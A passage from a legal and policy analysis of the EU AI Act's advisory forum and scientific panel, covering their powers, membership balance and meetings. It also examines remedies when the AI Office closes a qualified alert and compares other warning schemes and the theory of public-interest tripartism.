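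The forum's members can include providers' competitors, so they should not vote on fines or see providers' confidential documents, which could reveal how a rival trains a model. But this doesn't justify stopping the forum from writing opinions on its own initiative, since it could base them on public information.

### Whether it can choose its own subjects

Article 67 allows the forum to prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission". One could argue that the forum may also write opinions unasked, because the word "only" does not appear before that phrase and the forum's general task of giving advice does not depend on a request.

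The argument against this is stronger, so the forum probably cannot write opinions on its own initiative. The phrase about requests would have little purpose if it could. The lawmakers also treated the European Artificial Intelligence Board differently, since its rules of procedure allow it to give opinions on its own initiative.

Neither the forum's terms of reference nor its rules of procedure can change this, because both rank below the Act. The rules of procedure could still help by giving members a way to propose subjects to the Commission. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, a news item of 20 November 2026, describes the new rules as a clear framework for the forum's work and decisions, but does not mention whether they let members propose subjects.

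The forum can do a fair amount without a request. Suppose consumer groups on the forum hear from parents that a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, pressures teenagers to pay for longer conversations. The forum could set up a sub-group and invite psychologists and the app's maker to a meeting. The company could decline to come, and the forum could not demand its data. If the Commission did not want an opinion on the app, the forum could ask whether the AI Board wanted one, and a member state worried about the same problem might support it there. If the Board also declined, the forum could still use its annual report to describe what it had learned.

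That would be slow, since the report is annual. The Commission could solve the problem without amending the Act by giving the forum a standing request to write about any subject that, say, a third of its members considered urgent. This would satisfy even a strict reading of Article 67, because the Commission would have requested the work. Members might use the standing request to lobby for their own interests, but the Commission could ignore a bad opinion as easily as it can now.

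### The forum's role in standards

The forum's most secure right concerns standards. A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the matching requirements of the AI Act. Many of those requirements are vague, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for a high-risk system, so in practice the standards will determine much of what companies have to do.

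The Commission must consult the forum and other stakeholders when it prepares a request for standards under Article 40, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). It must also consult the forum when it drafts common specifications under Article 41, which are rules the Commission can write itself if the standards organisations do not deliver suitable standards.

Being consulted on requests for standards gives the forum limited influence. A request sets the subjects and the deadline, but the standards organisations then decide the details, such as how to test a system's accuracy, and Article 40 does not require anyone to consult the forum about the result. The Commission also made its original request for AI standards in May 2023, three years before the forum had any members, so the forum can only influence amendments and later requests.

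The forum would have more influence over common specifications, because the Commission has to consult it on their text. The specifications could become important if the standards for high-risk systems are not ready shortly before December 2027, when the obligations for most of these systems begin to apply.

The forum's permanent members include the three European standards organisations: CEN (most subjects), CENELEC (electrical engineering) and ETSI (telecommunications). They are best placed to judge whether a deadline for a standard is realistic, but they also have an interest in the answer, because common specifications would replace standards they had failed to deliver. The forum would give better advice on this subject if it recorded their views separately.

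### Who the members are

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA (2026)) and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are the other two permanent members. The five permanent members and the 174 appointed by the Commission make a total of 179. The AI Office can also invite stakeholders to attend as observers, according to the European Commission. The balance rules in Article 67 cover only members, so in principle the AI Office could invite observers from one side without inviting any from the other.

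Many members of the forum speak for an organisation, whereas the scientific panel's experts serve in a personal capacity. Open Future (2026), a civil society group, describes Zuzanna Warso as its representative. Catelijne Muller, the president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2026), is also a member. Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) describes another member as a professor of engineering. The Spanish research centre TECNALIA (2026) has one employee on the forum and another on the scientific panel.

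Trade associations are also on the forum. The European AI Forum, a network of national AI associations, announced in its *EAIF newsletter* (2026) that members of the network had joined. Brejlová's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reports that Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, is also a member, and its headline presents him as Czechia's representative. The Commission aimed for geographical balance, but the chair of a trade association will probably speak mainly for its members, whose interests may differ from those of Czech consumers or workers.

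Article 67 does not exclude providers of general-purpose AI models. It requires a balance between small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "other undertakings", so the Commission has to appoint some larger companies. This is reasonable for a body meant to represent interests. Companies know which rules are hard to follow, and it is better for them to make their case in front of consumer groups than in private meetings with officials.

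### Whether the membership is balanced

Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial side, between SMEs and other companies. It doesn't define "balanced" or set quotas. More importantly, it has no rule for balance within the non-commercial side, so the Commission could give most of those seats to academics and very few to groups that represent consumers, workers or people harmed by AI systems.

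The Commission's announcements do not break down the membership by category, and refer readers to the Register of Commission Expert Groups for the names. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation whose employee Karolina Iwańska is on the forum, published a partial count in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL reports that 36 of the 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profit, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that promote rights and the public interest.

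ECNL's count of 36 does not settle whether the Commission broke the balance rule. If half the seats were non-commercial, 87 members would be non-commercial, so 51 would have to come from outside ECNL's 36, mainly from universities and public bodies. That is possible, because academia is one of the main groups on the forum. But there could be fewer than 36 public-interest groups, since trade associations are often legally non-profits even though they represent companies. Research centres that work for industry are also hard to classify. The Commission could clear this up by publishing how it classified each member when it made the appointments.

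ECNL's complaint is more convincing as a criticism of the Act. A machine learning professor may have no commercial interest in the rules, but she doesn't represent disabled people or warehouse workers. Counting her on the same side as their organisations can make the forum look balanced even when the people most affected by AI systems have few seats.

How much this matters depends on how the forum makes decisions. If it adopted opinions by a simple majority of its 174 appointed members, an opinion would need 88 votes, so the 36 non-profits would need 52 votes from other members. Majority voting seems a poor method for an advisory body anyway. The Commission can learn more from an opinion that explains where and why app makers and consumer groups disagree than from a compromise vague enough for both to accept. The forum should preferably publish minority views alongside every opinion.

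The composition of sub-groups may matter even more. In a three-hour meeting, 174 members would have about one minute each to speak, so most of the serious work will have to happen in smaller groups. The balance rule in Article 67 applies to the forum's membership and the choice of co-chairs, but not to sub-groups. Before the November meeting, ECNL identified the composition of sub-groups and the voting rules as open questions that would decide whether the forum was fair. It also sent the Commission recommendations for the rules of procedure on behalf of human rights groups and public-interest researchers.

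### The meetings of June and November 2026

The forum first met online on 19 June 2026. Members discussed their working arrangements and priorities, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026). The Commission presented its draft code of practice on labelling and detecting AI-generated content. It also asked for first reactions to problems with standards and to its draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

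These were suitable subjects for the forum, because companies and affected groups often disagree about what should count as high-risk. But the forum had no co-chairs, rules of procedure or sub-groups, so its members could hardly prepare a joint position. Stakeholders outside the forum could also comment in a consultation that ran until 23 July. At that stage, members probably gained little more than an early presentation.

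The second meeting took place in Brussels on 16 November, with some members online. The forum elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera represents the non-commercial members and is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, which works on fundamental rights in technology law. Catarina Nunes Santos represents the commercial members and is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI software for predictive analytics.

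Having a co-chair from each side gives civil society a stronger position than its share of the seats alone would, especially if the co-chairs have to agree on the agenda. It is also encouraging that the commercial members chose someone from Starkdata, which uses AI to analyse business data, rather than from a laboratory that builds the most capable models. Starkdata's problems with the Act are likely to be closer to those of an ordinary European business.

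The co-chairs' two-year terms run until November 2028, but the members' first terms end in June 2028, so the co-chairs can finish their terms only if the Commission renews their membership. This gives the Commission some leverage over the people who are supposed to present the forum's criticism to it.

At the November meeting, the AI Office updated members on its enforcement work and on recent AI capabilities and incidents, including the use of AI to automate AI research. It then presented possible subjects for the forum's advice. Members chose to join a discussion on either AI companions or AI agents, then reported their main conclusions to the whole forum.

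AI companions are a particularly good subject for the forum. Some important questions about them are technical, but others are about how children and lonely people use them, and consumer and disability groups may understand that better than engineers do.

The topic of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, overlaps more with the scientific panel's work on loss of control. The forum can still contribute, because the panel's alerts must concern models, while many of the problems with agents arise in finished products. For instance, a small business might want to know who is responsible if an agent it has bought deletes a customer's records. The panel's leaders discussed cooperation at the forum's meeting, which should help the two bodies avoid studying the same questions.

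The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a finished opinion. This is unsurprising, since the forum adopted its decision-making rules that day, almost a quarter of the way through its first term.

### The criticism of the late start

The call for applications opened on 17 July 2025 and closed on 14 September, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). The Commission announced the members eight and a half months later. The panel's appointments took just as long, but officials had to check its candidates for conflicts of interest. Forum members do not have to be independent of AI companies, so the delay in appointing them is harder to excuse.

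On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individual researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, to complain that the office had not provided enough information about the timetable despite several requests. The signatories of the letter, which ECNL (2026) published, included Amnesty International, the European Disability Forum, the consumer organisation BEUC and CDT Europe, whose deputy director now co-chairs the advisory forum.

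The signatories argued that the forum was the Act's only formal mechanism for gathering advice from different kinds of stakeholders. Without it, they wrote, the AI Office and the AI Board were discussing prohibited practices, high-risk systems and fundamental rights mainly between themselves. Outsiders could still contribute, but they needed contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how its institutions work, which groups representing the people most at risk from AI often lack.

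They also regretted that the forum could not advise on changes to the Act. ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), a statement accompanying the letter, says the Commission instead discussed the Digital Omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives. The lawmakers had settled the Omnibus text by the time the forum first met, and the Council formally adopted it ten days later.

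The forum might have had little effect on the Omnibus even if the Commission had appointed it promptly. The Commission published its proposal in November 2025, two months after applications closed, so only a very fast appointment would have let members comment on a draft. They could have advised during the negotiations that followed, but probably only if the Commission or the AI Board had asked. The Board might well have done so, and a public disagreement between companies and civil society over the postponed obligations would have been useful to the Parliament.

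ECNL's July article also lists the guidelines on high-risk systems among the discussions the forum missed. This is only partly right, because the Commission presented draft guidance at the June meeting while the consultation was still open. The forum did miss the chance to influence the first draft, which is often easier than changing a published one.

The Commission has not directly answered most of this criticism in its announcements. It met the letter's main demand by appointing the forum less than five weeks later, but its press release does not explain the delay. Officials could have told applicants when to expect a decision, even though sorting through more than 700 applications while balancing interests, gender, geography and expertise must have taken some time.

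ECNL also worries that the Commission will treat consulting the forum as "box-ticking". The November meeting is a modest reason for optimism, because the AI Office asked for advice on two important subjects and let members discuss them in small groups. A better test will be whether the Office acts on the advice and, when it doesn't, explains why.

### The cost of taking part

Forum members receive no fee, but they were expected to take an active part in meetings, sub-groups and written work, according to the construction research network ECTP's summary of the call for applications. Members of the scientific panel can be paid for tasks that the AI Office requests.

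The burden is much heavier for small organisations. If a member spends two days a month on the forum, a charity with four employees who each work 220 days a year would use almost 3% of its working time. A large technology company with 50 people working on regulation would use about 0.2% of that team's time. The company may also recover the money if the forum's advice leads to rules that are cheaper to comply with, while the charity has to persuade a donor to pay.

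The delay made this worse. In their April letter, the civil society groups said that they and many academic researchers had limited and uncertain funding, and needed predictable timetables to raise money and keep staff available. An organisation that applied in September 2025 had to wait until June 2026 to learn whether it would need someone for the forum.

Unpaid work could therefore undo the balance that Article 67 requires. If sub-groups depend on volunteers, the companies with the most staff can join all of them and write most of the drafts, even if they hold few seats. Online meetings reduce travel costs, but members still need time to read a 100-page draft.

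Paying small non-profits for their time would be cheap. Paying all 36 non-profit members for 24 days a year, at an illustrative €300 a day, would cost about €260,000 a year. Any group worried that the money would make it less willing to criticise the Commission could refuse it. The forum could also limit each organisation to one or two sub-groups, which would cost nothing and stop the largest members from dominating them all.

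## Can the AI Office ignore an alert?

The AI Office cannot lawfully ignore a qualified alert, but it can evaluate one, decide to do nothing and close it without saying why. The scientific panel, its members and civil society groups probably could not challenge that decision in court. They could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies but cannot overrule them. Several other schemes give outside warnings more force, mainly by requiring the authority to explain why it has not acted.

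### What the AI Office has to do

The AI Office has to reach a decision on every alert, but the law hardly limits what it can decide, because Article 90 only says that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Office must still evaluate each alert, and in *Technische Universität München* (1991), a customs case, the Court of Justice held that an authority with wide discretion must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially. An official would break that rule by closing an alert without reading it, but not by reading it, finding the evidence thin and choosing to spend her time on another model. If the Office gave no reasons, the panel would struggle to tell which had happened.

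### Whether anyone could have the decision annulled

Suppose the panel votes 40 to 5 to send an alert about a model that can plan attacks on power grids, and the AI Office closes the alert ten days later without explanation. The obvious remedy is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU courts strike down unlawful acts. Applicants have two months to sue.

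The court would first ask whether closing an alert has binding legal effects, because it can review only acts that do. The panel could argue that it does, because the regulation calls it a decision and it ends a formal procedure. But closing an alert changes nobody's rights or duties. The provider has the same obligations as before, the AI Office can still investigate the model, and the panel can send another alert.

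Two precedents also favour the Commission. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court, and the Court of Justice held that individuals could not force the Commission to use a discretionary power of that kind. In *max.mobil* (2005), a mobile phone company complained that Austria was favouring a competitor, and the court held that the company could not challenge the Commission's letter declining to act. Both cases concerned action against governments, so they do not settle the question for AI companies, but the word "may" in Article 90 also suggests that the Commission can choose whether to act.

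Even if the court could review the decision, the applicant would need standing, which is the right to bring the case. A person can challenge a decision that an EU body has addressed to them. Anyone else normally has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann* (1963), in which a German clementine importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany cut the duty on the fruit. The Court of Justice held that applicants must have an attribute or be in a situation that sets them apart from everyone else. The importer failed this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

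The panel would have the best claim to be set apart, since nobody else can send an alert. But it is a group of advisers without legal personality, so it may not count as a "legal person" able to sue. The EU courts have occasionally been flexible about this when an institution had treated a group as a separate entity. Article 263 also lets a few bodies, such as the Committee of the Regions, sue to protect their own powers, but the panel is not one of them.

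As a natural person, a panel member can sue in her own name, but closing an alert does not affect her legal position, even if she wrote the alert. She would be much better placed to sue if the Commission dismissed her from the panel, because the Commission would address that decision to her.

A civil society group has the weakest case for standing. In 1998 the Court of Justice refused standing to Greenpeace and local residents who objected to EU funding for two power stations in the Canary Islands. In *Carvalho* (2021) it denied standing to families who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak, although climate change affected each of them differently. Under the *Plaumann* test, the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is to sue over it. This is a particular problem for systemic risks, which the AI Act defines partly by how widely they can spread.

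If the Commission fines a provider or restricts its model, the provider can challenge the decision in court as its addressee. The AI Office therefore risks a lawsuit from a well-funded opponent when it acts on an alert, but almost certainly faces none when it closes one. This may affect which alerts even careful officials pursue.

### If the AI Office never decides

Article 265 TFEU provides a separate remedy, an action for failure to act. It would be the natural choice if the AI Office let the two-week deadline pass without acting on the alert or closing it.

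The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue. A private applicant must also show that the institution failed to address an act to her, and recommendations and opinions do not count. That is a problem for panel members and civil society groups, because if the AI Office demanded documents or access, it would address the demand to the provider. The panel could argue that the Office owed it a decision on the alert, but it would again have to show that it can sue.

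A member state or the European Parliament could bring this action without showing that the failure affected it individually. They would have a reasonable case, since the panel regulation clearly requires a decision, but they might never hear about the alert.

The remedy is also slow and easy to defeat. If the AI Office missed a deadline of 22 February 2027 and a government complained the next day, the government could not sue before late April, and a judgment would probably take more than a year after that. The Office could end the dispute at any point by closing the alert, because the case would be about its failure to decide and closing the alert is a decision. Even if the government won, the court could only declare that the Office should have decided, not order it to investigate the model.

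### Complaining to the European Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman is a more realistic option. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in the EU, can complain to it about maladministration by an EU institution. Complainants don't have to show that the problem affected them. They must have raised the problem with the institution first and must complain within two years of learning the facts.

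The panel as a body might not be eligible to complain to the Ombudsman, but most of its members would be as individuals. A member would be wise to complain about how the AI Office handled the alert, for instance that it missed the deadline or gave no explanation. She would also be wise to leave out confidential details of the model. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files herself. A civil society group in Brussels could make the same complaint if it knew about the alert.

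The Ombudsman could well find that it was poor administration for the AI Office to leave 40 experts without an explanation, and recommend that the Office give one. The Commission can reject such a recommendation, but it then has to defend its refusal in public. The Ombudsman would probably not question the Office's technical judgement that a model was safe enough.

An inquiry can bring results too late to be useful. In a case described by the European Ombudsman, about access to documents on trade negotiations, the Commission reconsidered and released more documents, but by then the EU had adopted the AI Act and some of the negotiations were over. A similar delay would matter much more for an alert, because a company can release several new models while an inquiry is under way.

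A civil society group can also use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, to ask the Commission for an alert and any note on why the AI Office closed it. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it still refuses after a second request, the group can sue, because the refusal is addressed to the group. The Commission would probably withhold the alert itself to protect investigations or trade secrets. It would be much harder to justify withholding a list of how many alerts it had received and when it closed them, so a group would do well to ask for that first.

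### Who else can report a problem

The panel isn't the only outside source of warnings. The AI Act provides five other routes to the authorities, with different conditions for each.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model | Breaches by the model's provider | Examine it, with no deadline |
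| General complaint (Article 85) | Anyone | In practice, AI systems | Take it into account |
| National request about a model (Article 88) | Market surveillance authorities | The Commission's powers over model providers | No stated deadline or duty to give reasons |
| National request about a system (Article 75) | Market surveillance authorities | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | Say within four months whether it will act, with reasons if not |
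| Whistleblower report | People professionally connected to a provider | Models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Keep the report confidential |

Only downstream providers have an express right to complain to the Commission about a model. Their complaints can concern Articles 53 to 55, which cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and security. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants must explain why they qualify and give enough information for the Commission to assess the breach. They get a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit. The Commission does not promise to decide by any date or to give them reasons if it takes no action.

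A downstream provider whose complaint the Commission rejected might have a better chance in court than the panel would. The EU courts have let complainants sue in competition and trade cases where the law gave them a role in the procedure. But the AI Act gives downstream providers little more than the right to complain, so the outcome is uncertain.

Article 85 allows any person or organisation to complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement of the Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The AI Office has its own online complaint form for the systems it alone supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says public interest organisations can use this form. It covers many chatbots and the AI in very large platforms such as Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, according to *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, an article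 on the marketing news site PPC Land.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A consumer group can use it to complain that a chatbot illegally manipulates its users, but not that the chatbot's maker failed to test the underlying model for hacking capabilities.

According to PPC Land, whistleblowers can use a secure inbox to follow their report and answer the AI Office's questions anonymously. This is probably the most valuable of the five routes for uncovering hidden dangers, because an employee can know about a failed safety test that neither the panel nor any customer has heard of. An outside group can only tell employees that the route exists.

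National authorities can request action in two ways. Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, lets them ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider where this is necessary and proportionate. The new procedure for AI systems is much stronger. If the AI Office agrees to act on a national authority's request, it must also report major developments and the outcome, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. The panel has no right to such reports after an alert, even though these AI systems often run on the same models that alerts concern.

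### What a worried civil society group can do

A civil society group that thinks a general-purpose AI model is dangerous therefore has no formal procedure for complaining about it. The group also cannot turn to another regulator, because only the Commission enforces the rules on these models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

The European Commission's *Recital 170* page, on part of the Act's preamble, says that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. That may be true for a job applicant rejected by a hiring program because of her race, since she can sue the employer for discrimination. Existing remedies are much less helpful to a group trying to prevent a cyberattack that may never harm the group itself.

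The group can still write to the AI Office, and officials can act on a good email. It could also take its evidence to members of the scientific panel, who can start an alert on their own initiative. That may be its best option when the evidence is technical, such as test results that others can reproduce.

A digital rights group could also become a downstream provider by releasing a free app built on the model. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* covers anyone who provides an AI system that integrates a model, and a provider can be a non-profit that charges nothing, so the group would seem to qualify. It would take on a provider's duties for the app, and officials might regard the complaint as a trick. But the definition doesn't require the app to make money or have many users, so a group with a useful app and a serious complaint should be able to use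 this route.

A group could also complain about a model to its national authority, since Article 85 refers to infringements of the whole Act, and ask the authority to contact the Commission under Article 88. The authority would need a reason connected to its own work. For instance, if employers in its country used recruitment software built on the model, it could say that it needed the Commission to find out how the provider had tested for bias.

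Finally, some consumer organisations may be able to sue the provider in a national court. The EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations act for consumers as a group, covers the AI Act. The organisation would have to show that the breach harms or could harm consumers' collective interests. The provider would surely object that only the Commission can enforce the rules on models. It isn't clear who would win, so an organisation with little money would be taking a considerable risk.

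### What the 2026 rules give complainants

The Commission had a chance to give outsiders a larger role when it wrote its regulation on evaluations and fines. It published a draft on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final text in July. The Future of Life Institute's response, Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, made seven recommendations. Three of its requests concerned complainants and the public:

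- The Commission should treat a complainant's identity as confidential unless it gives a reasoned decision to disclose it.
- It should publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, without trade secrets.
- Civil society groups, independent researchers and affected companies should have a formal way to submit evidence during enforcement proceedings.

The final regulation does not expressly provide for any of these. Downstream providers are still the only outsiders with a right to be heard, and they lose that right if the Commission never opens formal proceedings, which is presumably how most unsuccessful complaints will end.

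The institute had more success on the independence of the outside experts who evaluate models. It had objected that the draft did not require them to declare their interests, and had asked for a power to end their appointments. The final text includes both the requirement and the power.

The request about identity deserves more attention than it got. Uuk argues that a downstream provider may depend on the company it complains about, which could respond by raising prices, giving it worse access or cutting it off. Under the European Commission's July regulation, people who voluntarily send in documents for a case agree that the provider under investigation may get access to them. That provider can see the file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, and the Commission must protect confidential information. If only the provider's outside lawyers are allowed to read something,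 they may not pass it on. A complainant could argue that her name is confidential information, but when she decides whether to complain, she can't be sure that it will be treated that way. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after it closes the case.

Civil society groups can send the Commission evidence without a right to submit it, but officials then need not consider or answer it. Uuk points out that EU competition law already lets interested third parties submit observations, so the Commission has long experience of handling such submissions.

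The rules on AI systems are more open in one respect. The Digital Omnibus, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires the AI Office to publish its decisions at the end of proceedings about the AI systems it supervises, and to name the parties. This seems to include decisions to close a case because the company did nothing wrong. So the public should find out if the Office clears a chatbot after formal proceedings, but may never learn that it closed an alert about the model behind the chatbot.

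The Commission is preparing detailed procedural rules for those cases. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November, the Future of Life Institute supports most of the draft but again asks for better protection for third parties who provide information.

### Four schemes that give warnings more force

Authorities elsewhere have to take outside warnings more seriously. Two of the schemes below bind the Commission itself.

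| Scheme | Who may file | Deadline for a response | Reasons for not acting | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Scientific panel, with 31 of 60 votes | Two weeks from a complete alert | Not required | Probably none |
| EU competition complaint | Anyone with a legitimate interest | None that binds, but the Commission aims for a first answer in four months | Required | Yes |
| European Systemic Risk Board recommendation | The Board, by two thirds of votes cast | Set in each recommendation | Required | None in practice |
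| UK super-complaint | Consumer bodies chosen by the government | 90 days | Required and published | Yes, on limited grounds |
| Aarhus internal review | Environmental groups and some other members of the public | 16 weeks after the period for filing ends, or 22 if extended | Required | Yes |

Under EU competition law, a business or consumer association can complain to the Commission that companies have broken the rules. Under Regulation 773/2004, if the Commission does not intend to act, it must give the complainant its reasons and at least four weeks to reply. If the complainant replies and the Commission is still not persuaded, it must reject the complaint in a formal decision, which the complainant can challenge in court.

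This doesn't force the Commission to investigate everything. In *Automec* (1992), the court accepted that the Commission can reject a complaint because other cases matter more, provided that it explains why. But the court can annul the rejection if the reasons are unsound, as it did in 1994 when the European consumer organisation BEUC challenged the Commission's rejection of a complaint about limits on imports of Japanese cars to the UK.

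Some complaints have led to large fines. The British price comparison site Foundem complained about Google in 2009, and the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017. Spotify complained about Apple in 2019, and the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in 2024. These cases are not typical, because the Commission rejects many complaints and complainants drop others. The Google case also took almost eight years and the Apple case five, and an AI company could replace its models many times in either period.

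An AI safety group might not qualify under such a scheme anyway. Under the Commission's guidance, complainants must show that the conduct is likely to harm them or their members, and a general wish to serve the public interest is not enough.

**The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)** is the closest parallel to the scientific panel. The EU set it up after the financial crisis to look for dangers to the whole financial system. It can't give orders to governments or regulators, but it can send them recommendations. They must report what they have done or justify doing nothing, a rule known as "act or explain". If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it tells the European Parliament and the Council, among others.

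The ESRB can also send a plain warning, which does not require an answer. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets, and in 2019 it sent six of them a formal recommendation because it thought the risks remained. This suggests that warnings alone had not been enough, although housing markets depend on much more than what regulators do. The evidence that recommendations can work is better. In early 2022 the ESRB published a recommendation that Austria introduce binding limits on mortgage lending, and Austria did so that August. But Austria's own authorities had also been worried about mortgages, so the recommendation was not the only reason for the limits.

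Central bankers and financial regulators hold most of the votes on the ESRB, and its recommendations often go to the authorities they lead. They can therefore exert pressure that the panel's 60 part-time academics cannot. The panel arguably has a greater need for a duty to explain than the ESRB does, because it has fewer other ways to get an answer.

Since 2002, government-approved consumer bodies in the UK have been able to make a **super-complaint** that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The competition authority must publish a response within 90 days, stating what it will do and why. The complaint can be about a whole market, so the consumer body does not have to prove that any company has broken the law.

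The scheme has a good record. In 2005 Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which banks were selling to borrowers who often didn't need it. An official inquiry followed, and banks were later restricted in how they could sell it. In 2018 the charity complained that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones. The financial regulator, which was already looking at insurance, banned this for home and motor policies from 2022. The scheme has succeeded partly because the approved bodies bring few cases and choose them carefully.

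Complainants do not always win. In 2009 the competition authority took no action on a complaint by the beer drinkers' group CAMRA about contracts between pubs and breweries. The authority had published its reasons, which gave CAMRA something to challenge, and CAMRA took the case to a tribunal. The authority then agreed to consult again, but came to the same conclusion a year later.

The Aarhus Regulation lets environmental groups ask an EU institution for an internal review of an act, or a failure to act, that they think breaches environmental law. They have eight weeks to ask. The group must be an independent non-profit that has existed for more than two years and has environmental protection as its main aim. Since 2023 other members of the public have also been able to request a review, for example with the support of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states.

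This scheme avoids much of the *Plaumann* problem. The institution has to send the group a reasoned reply, which is a decision addressed to the group. The group can therefore challenge the reply in court, even though the original act did not concern the group individually.

Until the EU widened the scheme in 2021, groups could challenge only measures aimed at particular people or companies, and the institutions rejected most requests as inadmissible. In the best-known success, the environmental law group ClientEarth objected to a European Investment Bank loan for a biomass power station in Spain. The bank refused to review its decision, and the General Court annulled that refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice confirmed the judgment in 2023, five years after the bank had approved the loan. The courts held that ClientEarth was entitled to a review, but they did not rule that the loan was unlawful.

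The four schemes suggest that a duty to give reasons is more useful for AI than a right to sue. The court cases took years, whereas British consumer groups got a public answer in three months. The ESRB's "act or explain" rule would suit the panel, which is also an expert body looking for rare but serious dangers. The British scheme would suit civil society groups better, because only a few trusted organisations can complain and they don't need inside information about a company.

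### The case for letting the AI Office refuse

There are good reasons not to make the AI Office investigate every alert. It has few staff for evaluations, and some of them may soon be busy with OpenAI and Anthropic. If an alert automatically led to an investigation, 31 panel members could set the Office's priorities without knowing what other work it had. Officials may also have confidential evidence that a risk is smaller than the panel thinks, or know that the company is about to fix it.

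Companies could also use complaints to hurt their rivals. An AI company trying to delay a competitor's launch could complain about the competitor's safety testing and hope that an investigation would scare off customers. Downstream complaints are a serious concern here, because a rival could qualify to make one by building a minor product on the competitor's model. The company complaining may have far more lawyers than the AI Office has evaluators, and even a weak complaint takes time to read.

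It's a much weaker argument against giving more force to the panel's alerts, because companies cannot send alerts themselves and a rival would have to convince 31 experts who are not allowed to work for any provider.

None of these arguments justifies closing an alert without giving reasons. The AI Office could still answer that the evidence was weak or that another model was more urgent. If it received ten alerts a year and each explanation took two officials three days, the explanations would take 60 working days of staff time, or about a quarter of one full-time job. Officials should already have done most of the thinking when they evaluated the alert. The Commission could add a duty to give reasons to its panel regulation with the member states' approval, without amending the AI Act.

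## How do the two bodies differ from public-interest tripartism?

Under public-interest tripartism, an outside group has all the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same right as the regulator to sue them. The scientific panel can see a little of the information and can make the AI Office evaluate a warning. The advisory forum represents more interests but can do neither. The European Commission chooses the members of both bodies, whereas tripartism relies on rival groups being able to replace one that stops doing its job. How much these differences matter is debatable, because lawmakers seem to have created the panel mainly to help a regulator that was short of expertise.

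### The problem that tripartism tries to solve

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed tripartism in the article *Tripartism* (1991) and developed it in the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They started from a dilemma about cooperation between regulators and companies. Cooperation often gets better results than enforcing every rule to the letter, because a company that trusts its regulator may find a cheaper or more effective way to reduce harm. But it also makes regulatory capture easier, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public.

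The same conditions encourage both cooperation and capture. The book describes a study of 96 Australian regulators by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite. Regulators were more likely to cooperate than to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, all in one industry, if the same inspectors regularly dealt with the same companies, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. People who meet often can learn to trust each other, but they can also find out who is willing to bend the rules. The usual remedies, rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, reduce the risk of capture but make cooperation harder.

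The AI Office fits much of this description. Only a few companies make the most capable models, its officials deal with those companies repeatedly, and it has wide discretion over what to investigate. But it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information within its first few months of enforcement, which is some evidence that it hasn't been captured. The risk of capture will probably grow as officials and companies get to know each other.

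### What an outside group would get

Ayres and Braithwaite would let a public interest group join the regulator and the company as a third player, with three rights:

- **Information.** The group and all its members can see everything the regulator can see.
- **Negotiation.** The group has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company make a deal.
- **Enforcement.** The group can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

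Their simplest example is workplace safety. A safety representative elected by the union would accompany the government inspector around the factory, attend the meeting at the end and receive the inspection report. If the inspector failed to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative could take the same enforcement action herself. Most Australian states had introduced similar reforms by the early 1990s. Victoria had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors.

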